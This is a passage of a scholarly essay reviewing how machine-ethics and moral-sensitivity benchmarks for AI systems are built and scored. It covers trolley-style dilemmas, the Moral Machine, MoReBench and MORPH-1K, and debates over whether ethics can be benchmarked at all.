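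One of their examples is a car that can take control from its driver. The example starts with three features: preventing a collision, staying in lane and respecting the driver's autonomy. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and gets (0, 0, 2). It also stores the reverse, (0, 0, −2), as an example of a wrong choice. In another case, the driver is drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. The ethicist thinks the car should take over, and the difference is (0, 2, −2).

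The program begins with a rule that accepts every choice and tightens it until it accepts all of the ethicist's choices and none of the reversed ones. After these two cases, the rule is that one action is preferable to another if

Δlane ≥ 1, or (Δlane ≥ −1 and Δautonomy ≥ −1),

where Δ is the difference between the two actions' scores. In words, the car should take over if this clearly improves lane-keeping, and should otherwise respect the driver's autonomy. A third case, in which the driver is speeding to a hospital, adds two more features, keeping to the speed limit and preventing imminent harm. After six cases, the rule has five alternative clauses.

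If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects a contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or use a wider range of scores. This is a good way to find a missing feature, but it works only when two verdicts clash. In the hospital case, the car's navigation system is set to the hospital, which indicates that the speeding may be justified. Privacy is not on the list, although some people would object to a car that checks where they are going before deciding whether to overrule them. The car has read the destination whichever action it takes, so privacy would score the same for both actions and the program would never need it.

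The Andersons tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88 per cent, and a majority gave the program's answer on every question. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, whose answers all matched. The other four matched in 95 of 112 cases, or 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also cases that the Andersons had used to train GenEth, and on those its answers were bound to match the verdicts they had entered. The test therefore mostly shows that other ethicists share those verdicts, and is weaker evidence that the principle extends to new situations.

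The ethicists could choose between the actions offered but could not add or reject a feature. Anderson and Anderson expected more agreement if they reworded the questions to "more pointedly reflect the ethical features involved". They are probably right, but the rewording would increase agreement by drawing the ethicists' attention to those features.

The Andersons also wrote that some of a system's most basic choices have an ethical dimension. Their example was staying awake instead of sleeping, which uses energy and shortens the machine's life. This suggests that they included the recharging robot partly because they saw recharging as an ethical choice, and not only because their architecture required it.

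### An open collection of dilemmas

Bjørgen and colleagues thought dilemmas from moral philosophy were less useful for benchmarks, because nobody expects a machine to compare ethical theories. They preferred "common sense dilemmas", such as the choice between baking a cake and killing the user, and "machine ethics dilemmas", which arise only when a machine makes the decision. For example, terrorists have driven lorries into crowds, and an automated lorry could prevent this by overriding its driver whenever people are in the way. But hijackers could then stop any lorry by standing in front of it, so the software would have to decide when to override the driver.

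The cake case is practical as a test item because the benchmark builder knows the right answer, though it is not a moral dilemma in the usual sense, since there is no serious objection to baking a cake.

They also built a searchable website where anyone could add a dilemma, with space for its features, possible actions and a version in formal logic. They first filled it by searching the machine ethics literature by hand, and said its success would depend on other researchers contributing. They worried about misuse, including people adding "something that does not qualify to be considered as a dilemma". A moderator would have to deal with such entries, and they hoped software would later judge how relevant a new entry was to the existing ones. These checks might have made it hard to add an unusual case, such as a robot's charging schedule.

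The University of Liverpool's data catalogue holds a copy of the collection, *DilemmaZ* (Bjorgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2017). According to the catalogue's description, the collection began as part of a university course and is incomplete. The catalogue's record dates from 4 January 2018 and has not changed since. The website could have grown after the team archived this copy, but there is little sign that it became the shared resource they had hoped for.

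### Coding the tunnel dilemma

Bjørgen and colleagues proposed describing every dilemma with the same eight features, most of which they adapted from the duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross. They marked an action with a 1 for each feature it has. They illustrated this with a case by Jason Millar. Sarah is riding in an automated car on a narrow mountain road when a child runs out and trips at the entrance to a tunnel. The car cannot stop in time, so it can either drive straight on and kill the child or swerve into the wall and kill Sarah.

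| Feature | Drive straight | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| Harms the owner or user | 0 | 1 |
| Harms a person | 1 | 0 |
| Harms an animal | 0 | 0 |
| Harms property | 0 | 1 |
| Allows harm from outside causes | 0 | 0 |
| Violates autonomy | 1 | 1 |
| Violates fidelity or truth-telling | 0 | 0 |
| Violates privacy | 0 | 0 |

Both actions violate autonomy because the car makes the choice instead of Sarah. Bjørgen and colleagues let whatever ethical theory a machine uses determine how to combine the marks. Counting them is crude because it treats a damaged car as equal to a dead child, but it shows how much the result depends on the list.

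| List of features | Drive straight | Swerve | Fewer objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original eight | 2 | 3 | Drive straight |
| Without property | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| With "harms someone who did not choose to use the car" | 3 | 3 | Tie |
| With that feature and without property | 3 | 2 | Swerve |
| The original eight, with "harms someone who did not cause the danger" | 2 | 4 | Drive straight |

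A reasonable person might want each of the added features. The child never agreed to the risks of automated cars, and Sarah did nothing to cause the emergency. A better rule would give a death far more weight than a dented bonnet, and then dropping property damage from the list would hardly matter. But weights would not settle whether the child's lack of consent or Sarah's innocence belongs on the list.

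Bjørgen and colleagues themselves recorded the conflict in two ways. Their second version of the tunnel dilemma, written for programs that reason with logical rules, describes the same situation but leaves out property and autonomy. Swerving violates only the duty not to harm the user, and driving straight violates only the duty not to harm a person, so there is one objection to each action instead of two against three.

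Removing privacy from the list of features makes no difference to the tunnel dilemma, because both actions score 0 on it, but it makes a large difference to the missed blood-pressure tablet. Suppose that messaging the son is marked as violating privacy and staying silent is marked as allowing harm. These marks record the conflict that Ana and Ben see. Without the privacy feature, the conflict disappears because there is no recorded objection to sending the message. Without the harm feature, the only recorded objection is to sending it, which matches Chloe's view. If the list has neither feature, both options score only zeros, and the case looks like David's notification setting. A builder who kept only cases with a recorded conflict would then discard it.

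### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest collection of answers to trolley-style dilemmas, almost 40 million decisions gathered through a website from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw pictures of an automated car about to crash and chose which of two groups it should kill. They usually judged 13 accidents in a session, and the software could generate about 26 million different accidents.

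The researchers chose nine factors to vary. Six described the characters: their species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status. The other three were whether the characters were passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians were crossing legally, and whether the car had to swerve to save the characters. The researchers calculated how much each factor changed a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else. For age, the difference was 0.49, so people spared the younger group about three times in four.

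The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were weak. The researchers grouped 130 countries by their answers into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. People in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America and France, had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. The participants were volunteers who found the website, so the sample does not represent any country's population.

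These results show how people respond to features that someone else listed. A visitor who thought that social status should never affect who lives could not say so and still had to choose a group. If she ignored status, her choices would on average show no preference either way. The combined choices of two people with strong and opposite views about status would also show none. An average near zero could therefore mean either that people consider a feature irrelevant or that they are divided over it.

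Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that the design produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally. In their own studies, which used a revised design, most people wanted cars to treat human lives equally. Awad and colleagues report that the 2017 guidelines of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving similarly prohibit any distinction based on personal features such as age. The commission therefore disagrees with the website's visitors about whether age should be considered at all, as well as about whom to save.

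The design also left out uncertainty about who the characters were and what would happen to them. Awad and colleagues accept that this is unrealistic but say it kept the project manageable. However, The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* points out that a preference between two certain deaths does not show what to do about risks. Suppose a car can let its elderly passenger die or swerve with a 30 per cent chance of killing an infant. If the infant's death counts as w times as bad as the passenger's, swerving is better only if 0.3w is less than 1, so w must be below about 3.3. We can't calculate w from the Moral Machine's 0.49, which is a difference in how often people chose each group.

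Researchers have since given similar dilemmas to language models. In 2024, Zhijing Jin and colleagues released MultiTP, a set of trolley-style dilemmas in more than 100 languages, and compared the answers of 19 models with those of the Moral Machine's visitors. How well the models matched people varied considerably from one language to another. The dilemmas use the Moral Machine's six factors about the characters in every language. If speakers of some language cared most about whether the victims were relatives, or about who had caused the accident, the test would not show it.

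### Is it a category mistake to score dilemmas?

LaCroix argues that using moral dilemmas as benchmarks is a category mistake. The argument can be set out in five steps.

1. A benchmark needs a correct answer to each item.
2. Philosophers design dilemmas to draw out people's intuitions and explain them, so a dilemma has no correct answer by design.
3. A builder who uses a dilemma as a test item must therefore get the answer from somewhere else, usually a survey.
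4. A survey shows what people think is right, which may not be what is right.
5. Therefore, the benchmark measures how closely a machine agrees with the people surveyed, and it is a mistake to treat this as a measure of how ethical the machine is.

On this view, Foot's comparison shows only that if people have certain intuitions about the driver and the surgeon, her distinction between duties explains why. It does not establish what the driver should do. LaCroix's main example of the mistake is the Moral Machine. One of its creators described it as a study of people's preferences, but three team members also proposed using the data to automate ethical decisions by a kind of vote. LaCroix worries that a company could one day call a car ethical because it does well on a set of trolley problems that researchers accept as a standard.

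The second step is too strong. In the PhilPapers Survey, only 6 per cent of philosophers said that there was no fact of the matter about the switch case, and more than three-quarters favoured one of the two answers. Many of them presumably think their answer is correct. Because people are so confident that the killing in the surgeon case would be wrong, that case is also useful for arguing against the view that only harm matters. But LaCroix's conclusion requires only that nobody can establish the right answer firmly enough to use it for scoring, which seems true of the switch case. LaCroix accepts that dilemmas could validate a machine if philosophers had settled on the correct moral theory.

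The argument also applies less widely than LaCroix suggests. LaCroix cites Bjørgen and colleagues as making the mistake, but the answer to their cake case is obvious without a survey. Anderson and Anderson wanted to use only cases on which ethicists agree, and said that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. Their questions may have other faults, but treating an open question as settled is not one of them.

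Someone who doesn't believe in objective moral facts might reply that public opinion is the best standard available. LaCroix grants this but says that researchers should then describe their results as facts about opinion. LaCroix and Luccioni made this point part of a wider case against benchmarking ethics in a later paper.

### What dilemmas can still do

Keeling defends trolley cases against the complaint that real cars will never face them. No real gas is an ideal gas, but the ideal gas law still shows how pressure, volume and temperature are related in real ones. Similarly, a simplified case can show that some feature of an act makes a moral difference. Keeling imagines a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd. An automated car could brake and let the crowd die, or save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would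 have to kill the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks this demands too much, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it must also matter.

He gives a similar answer to the objection that real driving involves risk. A car that weighs uncertain outcomes needs some measure of how bad each outcome is, and trolley cases help decide what that measure should include. He says the importance of features that trolley cases leave out, such as responsibility for the crash, does not make the features they include any less important.

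This last reply assumes that a feature that matters in a simple case matters in a similar way in a complicated one. Moral particularists deny this, because they think a feature can count against an act in one situation but be irrelevant in another, or even count in the act's favour. About a third of the philosophers who answered the 2020 survey's question on this leaned towards particularism, while 55 per cent leaned towards the opposing view that morality rests on general principles. If the particularists are right, a list of features from trolley cases would be a poor guide to what belongs in a test about driving, let alone one about care at home.

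Keeling and LaCroix disagree less than their titles suggest. Keeling accepts that trolley cases don't work as direct instructions for a car, partly because in real driving it is uncertain how many people are involved and what will happen to them. He wants philosophers to use the cases to work out what matters, and engineers to take the results into account. LaCroix also thinks dilemmas are useful for finding out which feature of a situation changes people's intuitions.

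A test could use them in that way without scoring the verdicts. A researcher could give a machine the bystander and footbridge cases and record whether its answer changes, or tell it that Carla needs her last dose and see whether it changes its verdict on Hal's break-in. The results would show which features affect the machine's decisions, and people could then argue about whether those features should. Bjørgen and colleagues similarly suggested that dilemmas could reveal which values a company had built into a system whose workings it kept secret.

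Nallur's defence is more practical. He argues that engineers need some objective way to test their machines and will keep using dilemmas until somebody proposes an alternative. He lists the four in common use, including the trolley and the cake. In the third, a robot must decide whether to destroy itself to rescue an object from a burning room without knowing how much its owner values the object. In the fourth, a care robot could lie to a patient to encourage exercise. He concedes that the selection may reflect the biases of the technologists who made it. The selection is also small, and only the care robot faces a choice that might come up in everyday life.

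### The decisions that dilemmas leave out

A machine can handle a dilemma as its designers intended and still lack the basic competence that Dennis and colleagues want to test. Most driving consists of choices such as how hard to brake near a crossing when a pedestrian might step out. Awad and colleagues themselves point out that automated cars will have to divide risks between people even when nobody is certain to be hurt. For example, a car that gives a cyclist more room may move closer to oncoming traffic.

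GenEth's driving cases are more realistic than the trolley problem, since drivers do drift out of their lanes. But an ethicist had already entered the scores for each action. A real car has to detect a person in the road with its sensors before it can apply any principle about harm.

A 2018 accident in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can go wrong at that stage. A self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street. According to LaCroix, the software apparently kept changing its classification of her between a vehicle, a person and some other object, and its designers had not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The Moral Machine could not have exposed either fault, because its characters were already correctly labeled. Millions of its visitors did give an opinion on whether people who cross illegally deserve less protection. The car's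 engineers in effect answered a similar question when they decided which pedestrians to plan for, though they may never have thought of it as an ethical one.

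## Noticing an ethical issue that nobody has pointed out

An engineer who could thoughtfully answer an exam question about jaywalkers may still not notice that a setting in a car's software raises the same question. This takes moral sensitivity, the ability to recognize that a situation raises an ethical issue and to identify which of its features matter morally.

Moral sensitivity, or noticing that a situation raises an ethical issue, is different from judging the issue well and from acting on that judgment. Suppose a manager tells an AI assistant to email a customer a sales presentation that contains a false safety figure. The assistant might send it without noticing that the figure could affect anyone's safety. It might notice but judge that one outdated number does no harm. Or it might judge that sending the figure is wrong and send it anyway. The customer gets the same email in all three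 cases, but the assistant lacks moral sensitivity only in the first.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, also separate understanding moral reasons from acting on them. They say that how well a language model understands moral concepts does not predict how it will behave. Most tests of moral sensitivity measure understanding, because the model has to describe a case instead of doing a job.

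### One case, written twice

Most test cases reach the model with their morally salient features already selected and highlighted, which Snoswell and colleagues call moral packaging. An invented case shows the effect. This is the packaged version:

> Priya works for a company that sells fall alarms to care homes. A slide in a sales presentation to one home says that an alarm reaches staff in 10 seconds, but since a software update it has taken about 40. The company may lose the contract if it corrects the figure, but otherwise it will mislead the home, and residents who fall may wait longer for help than the home expects. Should Priya insist on correcting the slide?

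In the other version, the same problem comes up in an email thread at Priya's company.

| Sent | From | Email |
|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:12 | Leah | Oakfield have moved us to Thursday at 11. Parking is behind the kitchens. Can someone check we have the right cable for their projector? |
| Mon 10:40 | Tom | Cable's fine. New logo is on every slide, and slide 3 now has that nice photo of the lady from the Millbrook pilot. Dev's moved to billing so I took him off the credits. |
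| Mon 14:05 | Priya | Slide 7 still has the 10 seconds from last year. It's been nearer 40 since the spring update. |
| Mon 14:11 | Leah | Leave 7, the handouts are printed and people love that slide. Lunch is the beef place again. Can you get the assistant to fix the fonts and send Oakfield the deck by five? |

Leah asks about fonts. Nobody in the thread mentions falls, residents or honesty, or asks what Priya should do. The vignette explains the problem to the reader, but to see it in the thread, an assistant would have to look at slide 7, work out that the 10 seconds is how long a fall alarm takes to reach staff, and connect the longer delay with somebody lying on a floor.

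The vignette's writer left out details from the thread that they decided didn't matter. Lunch is beef, the woman in the photo may never have agreed to appear in sales material, and Dev may have lost credit for work he did.

The question itself can also reveal that there is an ethical issue to find, as when a researcher shows a model the thread and asks which features are morally relevant. A stricter test would ask the model only to fix the fonts and check whether it mentions slide 7.

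### What existing tests ask for

Snoswell and colleagues searched the literature between March and July 2025 and found 69 papers, published since 2020, that tested the moral competence of language models. A paper can appear in several rows of this table.

| What the researchers did | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asked models for verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compared the answers with a reference answer | 52 | 75% |
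| Used artificial dilemmas | 37 | 54% |
| Used staged everyday scenarios | 24 | 35% |
| Addressed moral sensitivity | 23 | 33% |
| Used cases found in real-world sources | 14 | 20% |
| Tested whether a model knows it needs more information | 3 | 4% |
| Gave models raw material to extract the ethical details from | 1 | 1% |

A third of the papers addressed sensitivity, but nearly all of these tested how models handle features that a writer had already supplied. Some tested sensitivity only indirectly, by changing a detail and checking whether the verdict changed. The exception is Jiminy Cricket, whose text games mix morally significant actions with many trivial ones. But it scores what a program does, so a low score could mean that the program missed the ethical issue or that it was trying to win.

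Snoswell and colleagues say that packaging a case does 99 per cent of the model's work for it. Nobody has measured the share, so the number is a figure of speech. Snoswell and colleagues also decided for themselves which papers packaged their cases, and they had an alternative to promote. Packaging is understandably common, because a fixed vignette is easier to write and score than a month of somebody's email.

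### Taking the cues away

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, compared language models with people on packaged cases and then on noisier ones. For the packaged cases, they gave six models 12 vignettes from published datasets. For each vignette, the model listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, gave a judgment and listed what other information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. Then 590 other people read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task.

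For the noisier cases, which mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details, the researchers started from 351 unpublished stories. They picked 30 and had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and a moral philosopher then chose the best 12. This time professional philosophers answered too, and 586 people judged the answers.

The researchers gave each model a coefficient, β, and fixed the public's at zero. In the Bradley–Terry model, which they used for this, the chance that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is

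P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β)).

The table shows β for listing the morally salient features, with the chance it implies in brackets. A dash means the model did not differ significantly from the public.

| Model | Packaged cases | Noisier cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | – |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 (45%) |
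| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

No model did significantly worse than the public on the packaged cases, and none did significantly better at finding features in the noisier ones. Claude and Gemini also did worse at weighting features in the noisier cases, but no model differed significantly from the public in giving reasons or drawing conclusions. These results are consistent with the models being good at reasoning about features but worse at finding them.

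The experiments don't quite establish that, because noise wasn't the only difference between them. The stories were different, the human answers came from different people, and the judges lived mostly in North America for the packaged cases and mostly in Britain for the noisier ones. Writing a tidy and a cluttered version of each story would have isolated the effect of noise. The researchers also used the best of several human answers to each case but only the first answer from each model. This favoured the humans in both experiments, so it can't explain the reversal by itself, but it makes the models look worse than a comparison with a typical person would.

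All six models are now old. Later studies have used newer ones, though with different methods.

### Adding clutter to a clear case

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, kept the cases unchanged and added irrelevant material before them. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, a third of them pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, such as a description of a foul smell. They used both with scenarios from MoralChoice, a dataset of choices between two actions, and added the stories to items from the Norm Bank and posts from "Am I the Asshole?". If a model's verdict changes after it reads about a bad smell, something that shouldn't matter has affected the verdict.

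In MoralChoice's hard dilemmas, the stories shifted the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In its easy cases, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, unpleasant stories made Llama 3.2 3B about 30 points less likely to choose the action that followed moral rules. Unpleasant stories also made Gemma 3 4B 48 points more likely to call an act in the Norm Bank wrong. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

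However, three of the four models in the main tests were very small, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, was consistently less affected. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports mixed results for changes that add no moral evidence. Small edits to the wording had little effect, but retelling a dilemma from another point of view, or asking for the explanation before the verdict, changed whom the models blamed.

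*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* introduced MORPH-1K, a benchmark that applies the same idea to lists of features instead of verdicts. GPT-5.4 wrote thousands of short cases, each based on one or two moral foundations, and the researchers kept 1,000. They then added Shaw's stories, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without these additions.

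To compare the lists, the researchers used a program that turns each feature into a vector, a long row of numbers, so that features with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way. If a model lists features a₁ to aₙ for the clean case and features b for the cluttered one, the similarity is

S = (1/n) × the sum, over each aᵢ, of its highest cosine with any b.

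They also calculated the measure in the other direction. The models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists for unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, so the models were describing much the same problem with and without the clutter. A tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored close to the level for unrelated cases in several conditions, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

But an average can hide the loss of one important feature. Suppose a model lists five features for the clean version of the fall-alarm case. Four have matches in the cluttered version with a cosine of 0.90. The fifth, the danger to residents, is missing, and its nearest match has a cosine of only 0.60. The average similarity is (4 × 0.90 + 0.60) / 5 = 0.84, well within the range that the eight models achieved. The clutter did significantly change how many features most of the models listed. The researchers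 think this mainly reflects how finely a model divided up the same content, but they accept that their measure may be too coarse to show some real changes.

*A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, which Kilov led, presents its results as contradicting the pessimism of earlier work by Kilov and colleagues and by Shaw and colleagues. The three sets of results are easier to reconcile than that framing suggests, because a model can list the same features whether or not it has read about a bad smell and still weigh them differently, which would change its verdict but not its MORPH-1K score.

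MORPH-1K also keeps most of the cues that mark a case as moral. The researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to include a clear moral tension in every case, and they favoured cases that scored highly for moral vocabulary. When they added irrelevant details, they kept the original wording, whereas the earlier experiment removed the loaded words. The newer results are good evidence that models from early 2026 can ignore irrelevant details around a plainly stated moral problem. They don't show whether those models would find the problem in Leah's thread, where nobody states it.

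### Changes that might matter

A model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on a test with irrelevant distractors, but moral sensitivity also requires responding to changes that matter. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, on 302 dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. It varied each dilemma in up to three ways: spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victim's suffering vividly, or replacing a stranger with a family member.

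Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The 132 people surveyed on 20 of the dilemmas also shifted, most in response to the family version (about 12 points) and least when the consequences were spelled out (about 8). Most models, by contrast, responded most to the consequences. A model that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as they did.

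The changes come from research on what shifts human judgment, and a fact can influence people without being a good reason. Many utilitarians think a stranger's life matters as much as a cousin's, so they would want a model's verdict to stay the same in the family version. Someone who believes in special duties to relatives would want it to change. Sauter and Schirmer leave open how sensitive a model should be, but they made one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, respond more or less strongly to each kind of change by altering its internal activity.

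The vivid descriptions raise a similar problem because they make the suffering easier to imagine without changing what happens. Shaw and colleagues treated emotional material as a distraction, while Sauter and Schirmer treated it as morally relevant. The material differed, since a victim's screams are part of the dilemma and a foul smell is not. Still, both teams had to decide whether a feeling was part of the moral problem before they could interpret a shift in judgment.

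### Experts' lists of what to notice

*MoReBench* (2025) takes the most direct approach by having experts write down what a model should raise. Fifty-three people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 scoring criteria for 1,000 scenarios and weighted each criterion from −3 to +3. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. About 39 per cent of the criteria, or roughly nine per scenario, concern identifying relevant considerations. The rest cover matters such as clear reasoning and harmless advice.

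An AI judge checked each model's thinking trace, the text it produces before answering, against the list. Qwen3-235B met 69 per cent of the criteria for identifying considerations, GPT-5 56 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 53 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 32 per cent. Some companies release only summaries of these traces, so Gemini's low figure may partly reflect what Google left out. When *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* compared the final answers of 13 models on all the criteria, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest.

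*MoReBench* includes a small check that gives some idea of how far experts would agree with one another's lists. For 30 scenarios, other experts wrote high-quality essays of about 500 words, with one group arguing for one conclusion and a second group for the opposite. Scored against the lists, the two groups' essays averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1. The similar scores suggest that the lists don't favour one verdict. But both groups also fell far short of what their colleagues had asked for. The length limit must explain some of this shortfall, and differences over what is worth mentioning probably explain some too.

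*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, by Menghang Zhu and Seth Lazar, argues that scoring models against experts' lists of criteria underrates the models. They had models write scoring criteria for 100 scenarios, as the experts had. The lists by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 covered 89 and 88 per cent of the experts' content, but Llama 3.2 3B, a far weaker model, covered 81 per cent. Either listing considerations is easy or the AI judge accepted loose matches.

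Across 100 scenarios and 11 models, 5,748 criteria appeared only in the models' lists and 2,542 only in the experts'. Most of that gap is advice about how to reason, such as separating facts from assumptions. The counts were nearly even for criteria about consequences, duties and rights, or the obligations of a role, with 1,448 only in the models' lists and 1,330 only in the experts'. But the models raised some moral considerations that the experts often left out. Deception or manipulation appears 185 times among the criteria found only in the models' lists and 23 times among those found only in the experts', and respect for dignity appears 50 times against 4.

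Finally, Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 find and rewrite criteria that were too specific to one line of argument, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. This altered 44 per cent of the experts' criteria and raised the average score of 13 models from 70.9 to 89.3, although the models' answers stayed the same. Zhu and Lazar's objection to narrow criteria is fair, since under *MoReBench*'s own instructions experts were supposed to write criteria that most good answers would meet. But broader criteria are also easier to meet, and two AI models rewrote the criteria for scoring AI models, including themselves.

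The newest models in any of these studies date from the first half of 2026, and developers have released stronger ones since.

### Disagreement returns in the answer key

People can disagree about which features of a case are morally salient, as Ben and Chloe did about the missed tablet. Scoring a model's sensitivity requires knowing what it should have noticed, so the disagreement over ethical significance becomes one about the answer key rather than the choice of test items.

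| Study | What a model should do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Kilov and colleagues | List features that judges find convincing | Members of the public |
| Shaw and colleagues | Ignore the added story or picture | The researchers |
| *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* | List the same features with and without clutter | The model's own first answer, plus checks on the clutter |
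| Sauter and Schirmer | No fixed target | Survey participants, for comparison |
| *MoReBench* | Raise the listed considerations | One expert, with edits by another |

Kilov and colleagues avoided writing a list, so each judge had to apply their own. About nine people compared each pair of answers to each noisier case, and on average 73 per cent of them sided with the majority. If nine people chose at random, the average would be about 64 per cent. The judges therefore agreed somewhat on what makes a good answer, though part of that agreement may come from a shared preference for confident writing. The philosophers' answers did no better than the public's, which could mean that philosophical training doesn't improve moral sensitivity or that lay judges don't reward what it adds.

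The *MoReBench* experts wrote their lists openly, so anyone can read them and object. A second expert edited each list while looking at the original, so the edits don't show what that expert would have written independently. Two experts agreed well (κ = 0.75) on whether a given answer met a given criterion, but people can apply a list consistently without agreeing on what belongs on it. Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026), in an article also titled *MoReBench*, add that the experts came mostly from Western countries.

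MORPH-1K relies least on an answer key because it compares a model only with itself. Its weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong: if it overlooks privacy in both the clean case and the cluttered one, its score doesn't drop. The researchers acknowledge that a model could also do well by giving the same generic list every time. They assume that models handle the clean cases well, but they base this on earlier comparisons with human answers, which brings back the human standard they wanted to avoid.

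Shaw and colleagues also had to decide what is morally irrelevant. Some of the distractors they added would matter morally in other circumstances, but two experts agreed almost completely, on a sample of 30 cases, that these didn't matter in context. That is encouraging, though two people who work on similar problems may have the same view of what matters morally. They removed extreme events, such as a death in the family, from the distractors because these might excuse somebody from ordinary duties. Shaw and colleagues concede that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual".

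The categories for MORPH-1K's cases come from Moral Foundations Theory, which helps the test cover loyalty and purity as well as harm. But the theory doesn't determine which details of a particular case matter. Someone could use it to come up with a case about Dev's loyalty to his old team, but not to decide whether removing his name from a slide wrongs him.

The email thread shows how much the answer key can change a result. Assistant A flags only the false figure on slide 7. Assistant B also flags the photo, Dev's missing credit and the beef.

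| What the answer key contains | A finds | A's false alarms | B finds | B's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The figure | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 3 |
| The figure, the photo and the credit | 1 of 3 | 0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| All four | 1 of 4 | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |

Under the shortest answer key, A is perfect and B raises false alarms, while under the longest, B is perfect and A misses three-quarters of the issues. A test that scored only the false figure, which is in all three keys, would be much less open to dispute, but it would treat A and B as equally sensitive.

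A benchmark that rewards a model for every issue it finds, without penalising false alarms, would favour whichever model lists the most. *MoReBench* has a second score that adjusts for length for roughly this reason. Instructions also affect how much a model lists. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed much of the moral content in texts unless their instructions pushed them to find more. The same instruction might get an office assistant to mention slide 7, but it might also get it to question the lunch order every week, and people would soon stop reading its warnings.

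## Does disagreement make an ethics benchmark impossible?

If people can't agree on an answer key, perhaps nobody can write a correct one. LaCroix and Luccioni go further and argue that no benchmark can measure how ethical an AI system is. Moral realism is central to their argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines it as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of these claims are true. Error theorists agree that moral claims purport to report facts, but think none of them are true. Non-cognitivists think that a claim like "lying is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than reporting a fact.

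The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. A benchmark compares a system's outputs with a ground truth.
2. For a benchmark of ethics, the ground truth must consist of moral facts that people are able to know.
3. If moral realism is false, there are no such facts.
4. If moral realism is true, current methods still fail, because no set of examples covers the situations that machines will meet.
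5. Therefore, nobody can benchmark ethics with current methods, whether or not moral realism is true.

LaCroix and Luccioni also defend a weaker conclusion, that researchers who claim to benchmark ethics unjustifiably take moral realism for granted. Introducing their argument in a 2022 draft, they promised to use metaethics, the study of what morality is, to show why benchmarking ethics is impossible. In the version published in 2025, they promise only to show that researchers take contested claims about ethics for granted, though they still use the word "impossible" in the abstract. The weaker conclusion needs much less support because it requires only that moral realism is an open question.

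### From disagreement to the absence of facts

Disagreement alone does not show that there is no fact to disagree about. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), even John Mackie, the best-known error theorist, accepted this, because scientists disagree too. Mackie argued that moral disagreement has a different explanation from scientific disagreement. He thought people approve of monogamy because they live in monogamous societies, rather than the reverse. But that could be true whether or not there are moral facts, so at most it removes one reason for believing in them.

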